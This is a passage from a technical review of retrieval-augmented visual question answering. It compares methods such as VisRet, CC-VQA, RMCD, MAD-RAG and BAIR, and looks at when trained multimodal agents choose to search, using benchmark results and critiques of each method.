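The open models improved when given a single useful photograph. All three proprietary models did worse, even though the photograph showed the answer. Wu and colleagues attribute this to caution, because the models often replied that they could not decide. Such replies made up 15.8% of GPT-4o's answers and 16.4% of Claude's, enough to account for their losses of about 10 points. They can't account for Gemini's loss of 24 points, since only 7.4% of its answers were refusals. Gemini must have misread many photographs or abandoned correct answers it would have given from memory.

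The proprietary models' scores recovered with more photographs, but GPT-4o needed 20 retrieved photographs to match its closed-book score, and only Gemini gained substantially. Results were also better with one useful photograph and nine useless ones than with the useful one alone. Wu's team suggests that the models compare the photographs and so notice which one shows the feature. In their test of irrelevant photographs, those from the same species did less harm than those from other species, which is consistent with this explanation.

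The wording of the prompts is a more mundane possible explanation. Models given one useful photograph were told that it probably contained the key information, while models given several were warned that perhaps none would help. That warning may have let the models answer from memory again. The GPT-4o scores fit this explanation fairly well, since they return to the closed-book level and go no further.

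When given ten Wikipedia passages instead of photographs, all five open models scored 1.6 to 10.5 points lower than with no retrieved material, even though the search found the species' page for 97% of the questions. The study's design partly explains this, because o1 had instructions to avoid anything the Wikipedia description covered.

Luo's team ran 374 of these questions on its five newer models. One useful photograph raised their scores by 7.6 to 18.2 points. Adding more photographs sometimes lowered scores. Ovis2.5-9B fell from 70.9% with one useful photograph to 64.7% with three, and InternVL3.5-8B fell from 64.0% with one to 58.8% with five.

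### Drawing the picture before searching for it

When the query is a sentence, CLIP tends to match the things mentioned and miss how they are arranged. A search for a barnacle goose with its wings unfolded returns barnacle geese in any pose. *VisRet* (Wu, Wan and Chang, 2025) avoids this by first turning the question into a picture.

1. **Describe the view.** GPT-4o rewrites the question as a short phrase that names the species and the body part but leaves out the property asked about. A question about the pattern under a tawny pipit's wings becomes a phrase about a tawny pipit with the underside of its wings showing.
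2. **Draw it.** An image generator makes three pictures from the phrase.
3. **Search with each picture.** The retriever compares each drawing with the real photographs and produces three rankings.
4. **Merge the rankings.** A photograph's score is the sum of 1/(1 + rank) over the three lists.
5. **Answer.** The multimodal model receives the real photographs with the highest scores.

The merging rule favours photographs that rank consistently well. One that comes second in all three lists scores 3 × 1/3 = 1, slightly more than one that comes first, third and fourth (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.95). The drawing is used only as a search query, so a wrong colour in it has a limited effect on the results if the pose is right.

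With CLIP as the retriever, recall@10 on Visual-RAG rose from 58.3% to 64.5%. For a question about the petals of tower mustard, the photograph with the answer moved from 143rd place to 2nd. On 50 harder questions the researchers wrote, which compare a feature in two species, recall@1 rose from 22% to 46%. Most of that gain came from the first step, since searching with the rewritten phrase, without any drawing, reached 41%.

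The next table shows how well GPT-4o and the later GPT-4.1 answered with the photographs.

| Photographs supplied | Visual-RAG, GPT-4o | Visual-RAG, GPT-4.1 | Two-species questions, GPT-4o | Two-species questions, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 49.2% | 51.0% | 47.0% |
| 1 (2 for two species), original question | 47.4% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| 1 (2 for two species), VisRet | 49.2% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
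| 10, original question | 51.8% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 65.0% |
| 10, VisRet | 53.8% | 56.7% | 70.0% | 71.0% |

GPT-4o scored 1.1 points lower with one photograph retrieved using the original question than with none. Wu, Wan and Chang take this as a sign that inaccurate evidence can be worse than no evidence, but the difference is only about four questions out of 391. In the earlier Visual-RAG test, one retrieved photograph lowered GPT-4o's score by 19 points. The VisRet prompt probably prevented much of that loss by telling the model to extract what it could see, reason about it and check its conclusion, though the version of GPT-4o may also have differed.

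VisRet's best GPT-4o scores, both with ten photographs, were 53.8% and 70.0%. These were 5.3 and 19 points higher than without retrieval, and 2 and 7 points higher than with ten photographs from an ordinary search. The 7-point gain was on 50 questions, so it amounts to three or four answers. GPT-4.1 did no better on Visual-RAG with ten VisRet photographs than with ten from an ordinary search. The two-species test also excludes questions that both GPT-4o and its smaller version could answer without pictures, which leaves more room for retrieval to help.

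The method depends heavily on the image generator. Recall@1 on the two-species questions was 27% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 in place of OpenAI's gpt-image-1. Other failures came from the rewriting step, which once left out that the question was about a larva, and from the retriever, which missed a turtle because the background differed.

Giving the model the generated drawing without any search lowered GPT-4o's score on Visual-RAG to 42.5%, below its score with no pictures. On the two-species questions, GPT-4.1 reached 80% this way, higher than with any retrieved photographs. That result rests on 50 questions, and because a drawing contains only what the image generator learned in training, GPT-4.1 in effect relied on a second model's training.

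### Facts that only another picture shows

The most recent evidence comes from *Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, VC-VQA, includes 10,000 questions that each come with one photograph and need a second to answer. A question might ask what someone wore at a particular event, or how a building looked in an earlier period, while its photograph shows the same person or building on another occasion. The picture needed to answer it is in Wikipedia.

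| Model | Closed-book | Correct name added | Correct picture added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.6% | 57.7% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.0% | 57.5% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 53.2% | 55.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 53.2% | 53.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.0% | 51.8% | 70.6% |

The name added about 1 point on average across 21 models, compared with about 39 on the benchmark's other questions, which depend on written facts about people and things in the photograph. A model can't work out what someone wore on one day from knowing who they are, but the correct picture raised the scores of the first four models by 28 to 34 points.

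The closed-book scores seem too high for a test of memory, since a 7-billion-parameter model came within 5 points of GPT-5.4. Many of the features probably don't change between the two pictures, so a model can read the answer off the photograph it already has.

Actual retrieval recovered about a third of the possible gain. With a set of web tools, Qwen3.6-27B answered 62.2% of these questions correctly, 9.0 points more than with no tools, while giving it the correct picture raised its score by 28.4 points. Without image search but with the other tools, including text search, it scored 30.8%, 22.4 points below its score with no tools.

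## Retrieved text that turns right answers wrong

A single photograph showing the right feature of the right species lowered the scores of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. Accurate text can also turn right answers wrong, even when it raises the average. Text can mislead a model in three ways:

- The text is about the wrong entity, so it gives a true date for a different castle.
- The text is correct but contradicts what the model remembers about the right castle.
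- The text is correct and relevant, but with it in the prompt the model makes less use of the image.

Retrieved text creates a knowledge conflict when it contradicts what the model remembers or sees, as text about the wrong castle does. A model can also neglect the image when there is no such conflict.

Correct text should rarely spoil a right answer by contradicting the model's memory, because when the two conflict, the memory is usually wrong. Sometimes both are true, as with the years when builders began and finished a castle. The article may also not support the official answer, as the audit of InfoSeek found, so a model that copies a figure correctly from Wikipedia can be marked wrong. More often, the problem with this kind of conflict is that the model keeps its wrong answer even though the text gives the right one.

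### How often memory and text conflict

In *CC-VQA*, Hong, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,000 InfoSeek questions, first without retrieved text and then with the three best-matching Wikipedia sections, and counted the answers that changed. They did the same for their own system, also called CC-VQA.

| | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 16.82% | 10.53% |
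| CC-VQA | 18.63% | 7.69% |

It isn't clear what these are percentages of. The paper's definition suggests all 10,000 questions, which would make the net gain from plain retrieval 6.3 points. But its main results show a gain of 18.1 points on the full InfoSeek validation set, from 23.7% to 41.8%. Elsewhere the paper describes the 10.53% as a share of the questions the model had answered correctly closed-book. In that case the model lost about one right answer in ten, not far from the one in seven that GPT-4o lost with Google's results page. Neither reading reproduces the 18.1 points.

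The comparison between the two rows is safer. CC-VQA cut harms by about a quarter and raised corrections by about a tenth.

These counts include both cases where the retrieved text was about the wrong entity and cases where the text was correct but the model failed to use it. In one of the paper's examples of the first kind, the question asked where the animal that left some droppings is endemic. The model with plain retrieval named an opossum from Mexico, but the right answer was Australia.

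CC-VQA needs no training. It works in five steps:

1. The model writes down its own answer and some background from memory. The system treats this as one more passage alongside the retrieved ones.
2. For each passage, the model states an answer and the visible feature that supports it.
3. The model compares these features and lists the ones that tell the candidates apart, such as the stems of two kinds of mushroom. It doesn't choose an answer yet.
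4. An image-and-text matcher scores every sentence for relevance to the photograph and a more explicit version of the question. Language models number their input tokens (words or parts of words) to keep track of distance. For the least relevant 75% of sentences, the system advances this numbering by half a step per token, so that they take up less of the apparent length.
5. The model answers. At each word, the system blends the model's predictions with and without the text, depending on how far they disagree, how uncertain each one is and how relevant the sentences are.

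The fourth step relies on the finding that, for 90% of questions, the answer was in the quarter of sentences that scored highest. The retrieved sections averaged 107 sentences.

| Dataset | Plain retrieval | CC-VQA | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic-VQA, one-article questions | 36.7% | 41.4% | +4.7 |
| Encyclopedic-VQA, all questions | 31.2% | 36.1% | +4.9 |
| InfoSeek | 41.8% | 45.1% | +3.3 |

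On the 10,000-question sample, comparing the visible features added 1.9 points, blending the predictions added 0.8, and renumbering the sentences added 0.9. The weakest step was picking out the visible feature that supports each passage's answer. When people checked 100 cases, they accepted the model's choice of feature in 77% and its comparison of the features in 98%.

The gain was much larger when the researchers made sure that the correct section was among the three. Plain retrieval then scored 55.3% and CC-VQA 66.5%, a difference of 11.2 points. So CC-VQA not only protects the model from bad text but also helps it find and use the right section when the others are distracting. With real retrieval, the right section is often missing, and resolving conflicts can't supply it.

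CC-VQA also raised a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 47.7% to 50.8%. The version of that model trained to reason at length before answering reached 48.8% with plain retrieval and took 11.8 seconds per question, compared with 8.9 for CC-VQA. CC-VQA's gain therefore probably doesn't come only from extra computation.

### Weighing several passages

Another approach runs the model separately on each passage and combines the predictions. It builds on contrastive decoding. Before a language model writes a word, it scores every word in its vocabulary. Contrastive decoding computes these scores with and without a passage and subtracts one set from the other. For example, doubling the scores with the passage and subtracting those without it favours the words that the passage made more likely.

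Kim, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering*, extend this to five passages. Their method, RMCD, adds up six sets of scores, one for each passage and one for the model with no passage. Each set has its own weight:

weight of passage *j* = *M* − (*M* − *m*) × (*w*₁ − *w*ⱼ) / *w*₁

Here *w*ⱼ is the passage's match score after a softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The best match has share *w*₁. *M* and *m* are the largest and smallest weights allowed. On InfoSeek, *M* is 4 and *m* is −1, so the formula simplifies to 5 × *w*ⱼ / *w*₁ − 1. The best match gets a weight of 4, a passage with half its share gets 1.5, and one with a tenth gets −0.5. The run without any passage always gets −1.

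A negative weight lowers the scores of words that a poorly matching passage makes likely. If the fifth article is about elephants and the photograph shows a chimpanzee, RMCD lowers the score of "elephant". This subtraction can also raise the scores of words that make no sense, so RMCD excludes words that the better passages make very unlikely.

| Model | Dataset | Closed-book | Best passage only | Five passages in one prompt | RMCD |
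|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 (38B) | InfoSeek | 13.3% | 20.7% | 22.3% | 22.9% |
| InternVL2.5 (38B) | Encyclopedic-VQA | 19.8% | 37.5% | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| BLIP-2 (T5-XXL) | InfoSeek | 7.9% | 19.3% | 18.7% | 21.0% |
| BLIP-2 (T5-XXL) | Encyclopedic-VQA | 15.0% | 35.0% | 37.4% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | InfoSeek | 7.7% | 18.9% | 14.9% | 19.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | Encyclopedic-VQA | 13.6% | 23.8% | 22.6% | 27.0% |

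The Encyclopedic-VQA rows cover one-article questions. For InternVL2.5, the newest model here, RMCD beat a single prompt with all five passages by only 0.6 and 0.5 points. The older models gained more because they did worse with five passages at once. For LLaVA on InfoSeek, the simple one-passage version scored 19.6%, slightly better than RMCD.

The InfoSeek test was also easy because the collection held only 1,700 articles, all of them relevant to some question in the benchmark. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 2 million, RMCD still did best, and its lead over the one-passage version widened.

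Most of the benefit seems to come from weighting the good passages rather than subtracting the bad ones. With BLIP-2, removing all negative weights lowered the score by only 0.2 points on InfoSeek and 0.7 on Encyclopedic-VQA.

An oracle test from the same paper most clearly shows how much wrong articles can lower accuracy. With only the correct article, BLIP-2 answered 36.3% of InfoSeek questions correctly. When four other articles followed the correct one in the same prompt, accuracy fell 14.2 points to 22.1%. RMCD, which also used five articles, scored 38.0%. BLIP-2 dates from early 2023, and a recent model would probably lose less.

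On OK-VQA, replacing the answer-selection step in two existing systems with RMCD raised their scores slightly, from 51.2% to 51.9% and from 62.1% to 63.1%.

### When relevant text draws attention from the image

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When RAG Hurts*, argue that even good text can do harm, because the model then pays less attention to the image. Attention here has a technical meaning. A multimodal model turns both words and patches of the image into tokens. To produce the next token of an answer, it gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to 1. The larger the weight, the more that token contributes. The image's share is the sum of the weights on image tokens:

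image share = Σ *a*ⱼ, for all image tokens *j*

A share of 0.3 means that 30% of the attention goes to the image. The researchers measured the share on OK-VQA in each model's last layer, averaging over the layer's attention heads, which each compute their own weights. Adding relevant text lowered it by between 12.1% and 41.1%, depending on the model, and these appear to be relative changes.

Some fall in attention to the image is unavoidable. Attention weights always add up to 1, so hundreds of new text tokens will take some of the total even if the model uses the image just as well as before. Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, make this point about their own measurements of the same effect.

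The attention that remained on the image also moved. Zhao's team removed "sink" tokens, which draw heavy attention whatever the question and carry little useful information, then mapped the rest onto the photographs. Without retrieved text, attention was concentrated on the object the question asked about. With retrieved text, it drifted to the background or to other objects. The text tokens with the most attention were mostly function words, numbers and irrelevant terms, and the image regions linked to them were either spread evenly or the same wrong ones. This is better evidence than the fall in the image's share of attention, because longer input alone doesn't explain why attention would move to the wrong part of a photograph. But the paper gives only selected examples, with no count of how often this happens.

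Some of the harms on OK-VQA may also come from text about the wrong subject, because a passage counts as relevant if it contains the words of the correct answer. One question asks what it is called when a player misses the ball in the game pictured. The answer is "strike", so a passage about a labour dispute could count as relevant. Encyclopedic-VQA is less prone to this problem because its questions come from specific passages.

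### Repeating the question and mixing attention

The remedy, called MAD-RAG, changes how the model processes the prompt and needs no retraining.

1. The usual prompt has the image, then the question, then the retrieved text. A token can attend only to what comes before it, so the question tokens can draw on the image but not on the text.
2. MAD-RAG repeats the question after the text, so that the order is image, question, text, question. The model processes the first copy with only the image before it, and the second copy with the image and the text.
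3. In every layer, it mixes the attention of the two copies:

   new attention of second copy = *α* × (first copy's attention to the image) + (1 − *α*) × (second copy's attention to everything)

4. The model writes the answer from the mixed result.

The recommended *α* is 0.5. For example, the first copy might give the image 60% of its attention, while the second gives the image 20% and the text 70%. After mixing, the second copy would give the image 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40% and the text 0.5 × 70 = 35%. Smaller values of *α* worked best on Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek, where the text was more reliable. The method added about 10% to the running time.

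The table compares plain retrieval with MAD-RAG when both receive the passages labelled as relevant.

| Model | OK-VQA | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.5% → 70.2% (+4.8) | 53.9% → 63.1% (+9.2) | 44.0% → 50.2% (+6.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 66.8% → 71.3% (+4.6) | 61.2% → 69.1% (+7.8) | 46.3% → 51.6% (+5.3) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 62.2% → 66.4% (+4.2) | 75.6% → 80.1% (+4.5) | 51.4% → 54.1% (+2.6) |
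| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% → 64.9% (+1.1) | 82.2% → 83.3% (+1.1) | 45.7% → 48.4% (+2.7) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.8% → 70.7% (+0.9) | 83.5% → 86.1% (+2.6) | 49.5% → 51.3% (+1.8) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.0% → 69.2% (+2.2) | 77.6% → 84.0% (+6.4) | 52.7% → 55.9% (+3.3) |

MAD-RAG raised the score in every case, though by only 1 to 3 points for the two larger Qwen2.5 models. It also helped when the text came from a real search. On InfoSeek, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score with CLIP's first passage from 24.2% to 27.3%. With five passages, plain retrieval scored 9.9%, close to the closed-book 8.0%, while MAD-RAG scored 21.2%. Most of the extra passages were presumably about the wrong entity, so MAD-RAG also seems to limit the harm from such passages.

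Zhao and colleagues report that, with LLaVA-1.5-7B, MAD-RAG corrected 74.7% of the answers that retrieval had turned wrong on OK-VQA, 70.2% on Encyclopedic-VQA and 44.4% on InfoSeek. Those figures probably overstate the effect, because plain retrieval got every one of these questions wrong by definition and any change to the prompt would correct some of them by chance. A fair comparison would also include how many a simple rewording of the prompt corrects.

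It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from attention mixing. The researchers tested each part on OK-VQA:

| Prompt | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question, text | 65.5% | 63.8% |
| Image, text, question | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Image, question, text, question | 69.7% | 63.9% |
| The same, with attention mixing | 70.2% | 64.9% |

For LLaVA, repeating the question accounts for 4.2 of the 4.8 points and doesn't require access to the model's internals. For Qwen, repeating the question had no effect, and mixing added about 1 point.

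MAD-RAG sometimes gave a wrong answer where plain retrieval had given the right one. In these cases the closed-book model had often attended to the wrong part of the image, so mixing brought that mistake back. In the paper's examples, the model still answered correctly from the text after the researchers removed the image. More attention to the image adds little when the passage already names the right subject and contains the answer.

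### Too little attention to the image, or too much?

In an earlier paper, *Boosting Knowledge Utilization in Multimodal Large Language Models*, An, Nie and colleagues (2025) give nearly the opposite diagnosis, that models attend too much to the image and too little to the useful parts of the text. Their method, ALFAR, shifts attention from image tokens to text tokens in proportion to the text's relevance to the question, then weighs the model's memory against the text when scoring the next word. They report large gains over earlier methods on several models and datasets.

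Zhao's team reran ALFAR with the same passages that they gave MAD-RAG. The table shows the change from plain retrieval, in points.

| Model | OK-VQA | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −0.1 | −0.7 | −5.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +0.9 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +0.4 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.3 | +0.2 | +2.4 |

This is evidence against ALFAR, but it isn't conclusive, because a rival team ran the comparison. ALFAR also has two parts, so its scores don't show the effect of shifting attention alone. The same caution applies to MAD-RAG, since most of its gain on LLaVA came from repeating the question.

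The two diagnoses may not conflict. According to Zhao and colleagues, ALFAR's claim concerns the early layers and compares image tokens with the text tokens relevant to the answer. Zhao and colleagues measured attention in the last layer, across all the text. A model could attend too much to the image in the early layers and too little in the last. It could also give the text plenty of attention but direct it to function words.

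Jung and Wang's independent results weaken the attention explanation. They found that retrieved text reduced both the image's share of attention and how sharply that attention focused on particular regions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though, the drop was statistically the same whether the answer with retrieval was right or wrong, so it can't by itself explain the failures.

The position of the evidence in the retrieved text may matter too. Two medical models tended to copy from the end of the text, and were more accurate when the evidence was in its last fifth. If position matters, some answers with retrieval are right only because the fact happened to be near the end.

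The paper's own method, BAIR, restores the image's share of attention, and how focused that attention is, to their levels without retrieval. It also reduces the weight given to text at the start and end of the prompt. The paper compares BAIR with MAD-RAG on three tasks. The harm rate here is the share of answers that were right without retrieval and became wrong with it, and the correction rate is the share that were wrong without retrieval and became right with it.

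| Task and model | Method | Accuracy | Correction rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MedGemma-4B | No retrieval | 63.8% | | |
| | Plain retrieval | 66.3% | 28.0% | 13.6% |
| | MAD-RAG | 68.0% | 24.6% | 9.0% |
| | BAIR | 68.3% | 24.3% | 8.4% |
| People at work, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No retrieval | 84.9% | | |
| | Plain retrieval | 84.3% | 26.6% | 5.4% |
| | MAD-RAG | 84.4% | 25.5% | 5.1% |
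| | BAIR | 88.6% | 50.3% | 4.6% |
| Satellite scenes, SkySenseGPT-7B | No retrieval | 68.9% | | |
| | Plain retrieval | 65.7% | 44.7% | 24.8% |
| | MAD-RAG | 66.2% | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| | BAIR | 66.3% | 44.0% | 23.6% |

Pushing attention back to the image reduced harms in all three tasks, so attention probably contributes to them. On the X-rays it also reduced corrections, as expected if the model relies less on the text. The large gain on images of people at work is weak evidence about knowledge-intensive questions, because the test was whether the model used the right pronoun and the retrieved text was a gender-neutral article about the person's profession, so only the image could help. None of the tasks includes questions about named entities.

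Another result from Zhao's team suggests that the right balance between memory and retrieved text depends on how well the models can answer a dataset's questions from memory. The team also tested an older form of contrastive decoding, tuned to a negative setting. In the usual formula, a negative setting mixes the closed-book prediction in with the one made using retrieved text, whereas RMCD subtracts it. This helped all four models on OK-VQA, by 1.7 to 4.0 points, and hurt all four on InfoSeek, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. The models answered about 60% of OK-VQA questions correctly without retrieval, but only 8% to 20% of InfoSeek questions.

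So the evidence doesn't show which diagnosis is right, and neither seems likely to hold for every question. For example, a model needs the image to establish that the castle is Bouzov, then the text to find out who rebuilt it. A useful experiment would push attention in each direction, in the same layers of the same model, and count corrections and harms separately for questions that depend on the image and on the text. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) avoids the choice. Its method measures the conflict by how far the answers from the image alone and from the text alone disagree, and steers the model towards whichever source the user designates, so someone still has to decide which source to trust.

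### When the model keeps its own wrong answer

A model can also ignore correct text. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "prior override", one of six kinds of failure they found by reading wrong answers in *CLBench-V*, a benchmark of learning from supplied documents and images. They don't report how often it happens.

*V-Mem* (Kang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case, in a system that stores long conversations that include photographs and retrieves the relevant parts when a user asks about them later. The researchers examined 21 wrong answers to questions that came with a photograph, and in every case the retrieved conversation named the correct answer. In one, the conversation named a building as Hagia Sophia, but the model answered "Blue Mosque". In another, the conversation named a Brittany Spaniel, but the model answered "Cocker Spaniel".

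The answering model received a written description of each photograph instead of the photograph itself. When the description named the wrong building, the model followed the description rather than the conversation. The conflict was therefore between two pieces of text, one containing an image-recognition error, and it may not show how a model behaves when it can see the image. The Blue Mosque has six minarets and Hagia Sophia has four, so a model with the photograph might have caught the error by comparing visible features, as CC-VQA tries to do.

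Kang's team tried to fix the 21 errors by telling the model to treat the description as a guess, but almost none of them went away, and many right answers became wrong. The average score on the 468 questions of this kind, judged by GPT-4o mini on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.895 to 0.745. The descriptions had caused the errors, but they had also been the main source of right answers, and their wording did not show the model which ones were wrong.

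## Models that decide when to search

Retrieved passages can mislead a model, so one remedy is to have it search only when it can't answer from memory. This works only if the model can identify which questions need a search, and even a model that does so fairly well may be less accurate than one that always searches.

### When choosing beats always searching

Suppose that searching on every question would correct *p* wrong answers and spoil *q* right ones. On all other questions, searching doesn't change whether the answer is right. Xu and colleagues use two fractions to describe the mistakes of a model that decides when to search. The first, *a*, is the share of the *p* corrections that the model misses by not searching. The second, *b*, is the share of the *q* right answers that it spoils by searching.

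Compared with never searching, always searching gains *p* − *q* right answers, and choosing gains (1 − *a*) × *p* − *b* × *q*. Subtracting the first from the second shows that choosing wins only if

(1 − *b*) × *q* > *a* × *p*.

The left side is the number of harms avoided and the right side is the number of corrections lost. Dividing both sides by *a* × *q* gives (1 − *b*) / *a* > *p* / *q*. If retrieval corrects five answers for each one it spoils, the model must skip harmful searches at more than five times the rate at which it skips helpful ones. A model that chooses correctly 80% of the time on both kinds of question skips 80% of harmful searches and 20% of helpful ones, a ratio of four, so it would do better to search every time. Skipping searches at random gives a ratio of one, which is worse than always searching whenever retrieval helps on average.

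The researchers tested three versions of a GPT-4o agent. One decided beforehand whether to search, one searched and then checked whether the results were relevant, and one did both. The counts below follow from the published error rates. On 1,650 InfoSeek questions, Google's reverse image search corrected 221 of GPT-4o's answers and harmed 94, so the ratio had to exceed 2.35.

| GPT-4o agent | Corrections missed | Harms avoided | Ratio of skipping rates | Accuracy |
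|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always searches | 0 of 221 | 0 of 94 | | 46.91% |
| Decides whether to search | 38 | 31 | 1.9 | 46.48% |
| Searches, then checks relevance | 119 | 57 | 1.1 | 43.15% |
| Decides and checks | 128 | 67 | 1.2 | 43.21% |

The full agent had *a* = 0.579 and *b* = 0.287. It missed 128 corrections and avoided 67 harms, a net loss of 61 answers or 3.7 points. Most of the loss came from the relevance check, which rejected 54% of the helpful results and 61% of the harmful ones, so it separated the two little better than chance. If GPT-4o judged relevance by whether the page answered the question, it would have rejected many useful pages, because hardly any contained the answer and most helped by naming the entity.

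The formula reproduces these accuracies to two decimal places. That would be unlikely if the agents had written new answers, since small changes in a prompt alone flip some answers. The researchers probably combined the stored answers from the two earlier runs, so a working agent could do slightly better or worse.

A model that always chose correctly whether to search would have reached 52.6%, 5.7 points higher than always searching. That figure overstates what is possible, because some of the 315 flips were probably due to chance, which no agent can predict.

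The required ratio also varies greatly with the kind of entity. Corrections outnumbered harms by 7.4 to 1 on buildings, facilities and locations, but only by 1.4 to 1 on the other eight categories. If the agent that only decided beforehand had the same error rates everywhere, it would lose about 14 answers on places and gain about 7 on everything else. It might be better to always search on questions about places and let the model decide otherwise, but Xu and colleagues don't report the error rates by category needed to test this.

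The inequality leaves out the cost of searching. The agent that only decided beforehand whether to search lost just 0.4 points, and someone paying for each search might accept that loss if it saved enough searches.

### Training the choice

Those agents decided when to search by following a prompt. Since 2025, researchers have trained models to decide, usually with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, a judge grades the answers, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Nobody has to label which questions need a search. But if every right answer earns the same reward, training doesn't discourage unnecessary searches.

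*MMSearch-R1*, a model with 7 billion parameters, addresses this by lowering the reward for right answers that used a search. Suppose a right answer earns 1 from memory and 1 − *λ* after searching. If the model's chance of being right is *m* from memory and *s* with a search, searching pays only when

(1 − *λ*) × *s* > *m*.

With *λ* at 0.1, for example, a model that is right 60% of the time from memory should search only if searching would raise that above about 67%. The penalty makes the model skip harmful searches and some that would have helped a little, so it lowers *b* and raises *a*. *MMSearch-R1* matched a larger model that always searched, with over 30% fewer searches. It could call image search and text search once each, and its image search always used the whole photograph.

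Narayan and colleagues removed both limits in DeepMMSearch-R1, which can crop the photograph before an image search and rewrite a text query after reading the results. They first trained it to imitate 10,000 conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced on InfoSeek's training questions, half of which needed no search. A larger share of questions that needed a search made the model search too much and do worse on OK-VQA and its successor A-OKVQA, where most questions need no search, while a smaller share made it do worse on the harder datasets.

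The second stage was reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward for a right answer and 10% for correctly formatted tool calls. There was no penalty for searching, only limits on the number of calls and the length of each attempt.

The table compares DeepMMSearch-R1 with other ways of using its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the "always searches" row, the model had to run one image search and then one text search for every question. The researchers reran *MMSearch-R1* with the same search tools.

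| | InfoSeek | Encyclopedic-VQA | SimpleVQA | DynVQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 26.4% | 18.8% | 47.5% | 20.1% | 63.1% | 82.8% | 43.1% |
| Always searches | 41.1% | 39.0% | 29.7% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 32.6% | 36.0% |
| Chooses, prompted | 29.8% | 27.9% | 46.9% | 22.4% | 77.2% | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| *MMSearch-R1* | 41.3% | 36.9% | 53.9% | 40.1% | 59.9% | 71.3% | 50.6% |
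| DeepMMSearch-R1 | 47.5% | 52.3% | 55.9% | 45.9% | 67.8% | 73.5% | 57.1% |

Requiring a search every time raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points on InfoSeek, Encyclopedic-VQA and DynVQA, but lowered it by 18 to 50 points on the other three datasets. It also lowered the average accuracy of stronger models. OpenAI's o3 fell from 60.4% without searching to 47.5%.

DeepMMSearch-R1 beat always searching by 21.1 points, but a simple rule would achieve most of that gain. If the untrained model always searched on the three datasets where searching helped and never on the other three, it would average 52.1%, which is higher than *MMSearch-R1* and 5 points below DeepMMSearch-R1. The remaining 5 points may come from better choices about when to search within each dataset, but also from cropping, rewritten queries and practice on InfoSeek's training questions.

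The trained model used its tools on 87.7% of DynVQA questions and 43.5% of OK-VQA questions, so it learned to search more where outside facts mattered more. It still seems to have searched too much on easy questions. On A-OKVQA, it scored 9.3 points below the original model without search, and the reinforcement learning stage lowered its score from 76.9% to 73.5%. The researchers picked the questions for that stage to encourage more image searches, which may explain the drop.

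### An agent that almost always searches

Like *MMSearch-R1*, the agent in *Learning to Search*, published in April 2026, is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It learned only from worked examples, without the rewards used to train *MMSearch-R1*. At each step it can answer, search with the photograph, search with text, or write a caption to help it word the next query.

The researchers built the examples from the original model's failures:

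1. If the model answered a training question correctly without tools, the example showed it answering at once.
2. If it recognised the entity but lacked the fact, the example continued with a text search.
3. If it couldn't identify the entity, the example continued with an image search. If the answer was still wrong, the model then wrote a caption and a new text query.

The model was then trained on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard examples. Training covered only its own reasoning and decisions, so that it wouldn't memorise the retrieved text.

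| | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek | Answered without searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 20.3% | 23.7% | 100% |
| Always searches with the photograph | 22.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| Always captions, then searches text | 24.7% | 30.5% | 0% |
| Chooses, before training | 23.9% | 24.4% | 64.8% |
| Chooses, after training | 45.2% | 48.7% | 5.4% |

Before training, letting the agent choose when to search did worse than always captioning the image and searching, as it had with GPT-4o. After training, the agent searched for 94.6% of questions, and its average rose from 0.40 to 1.27 searches per question. Since it rarely chose not to search, training mainly taught it to search, pick a tool and word the query. That suits these two datasets, where nearly every question needs a fact that few people know.

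The table exaggerates the value of choosing when to search, because the two rows that always search appear to use the untrained model. Training also improved the agent's use of the text it found. Given the correct article, the trained agent answered 62.1% of InfoSeek questions correctly, compared with 41.4% for the untrained model, though some of that gap may reflect practice at giving answers in InfoSeek's format. On Encyclopedic-VQA questions that one article can answer, the trained agent scored 80.9% and the untrained model 78.3%, so the agent's gain on those questions probably comes mostly from finding the correct article.

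ReAG, a fixed pipeline that runs a search for every question, did about as well, scoring about 47% on both datasets with the same base model.

Many of the agent's searches were unnecessary. Of the questions the agent answered correctly after finding the right article, the original model answered about a third correctly without the article. Skipping those searches would have saved time, since the agent takes 2.1 times as long per question as the original model, but the agent would have had to identify those questions before searching.

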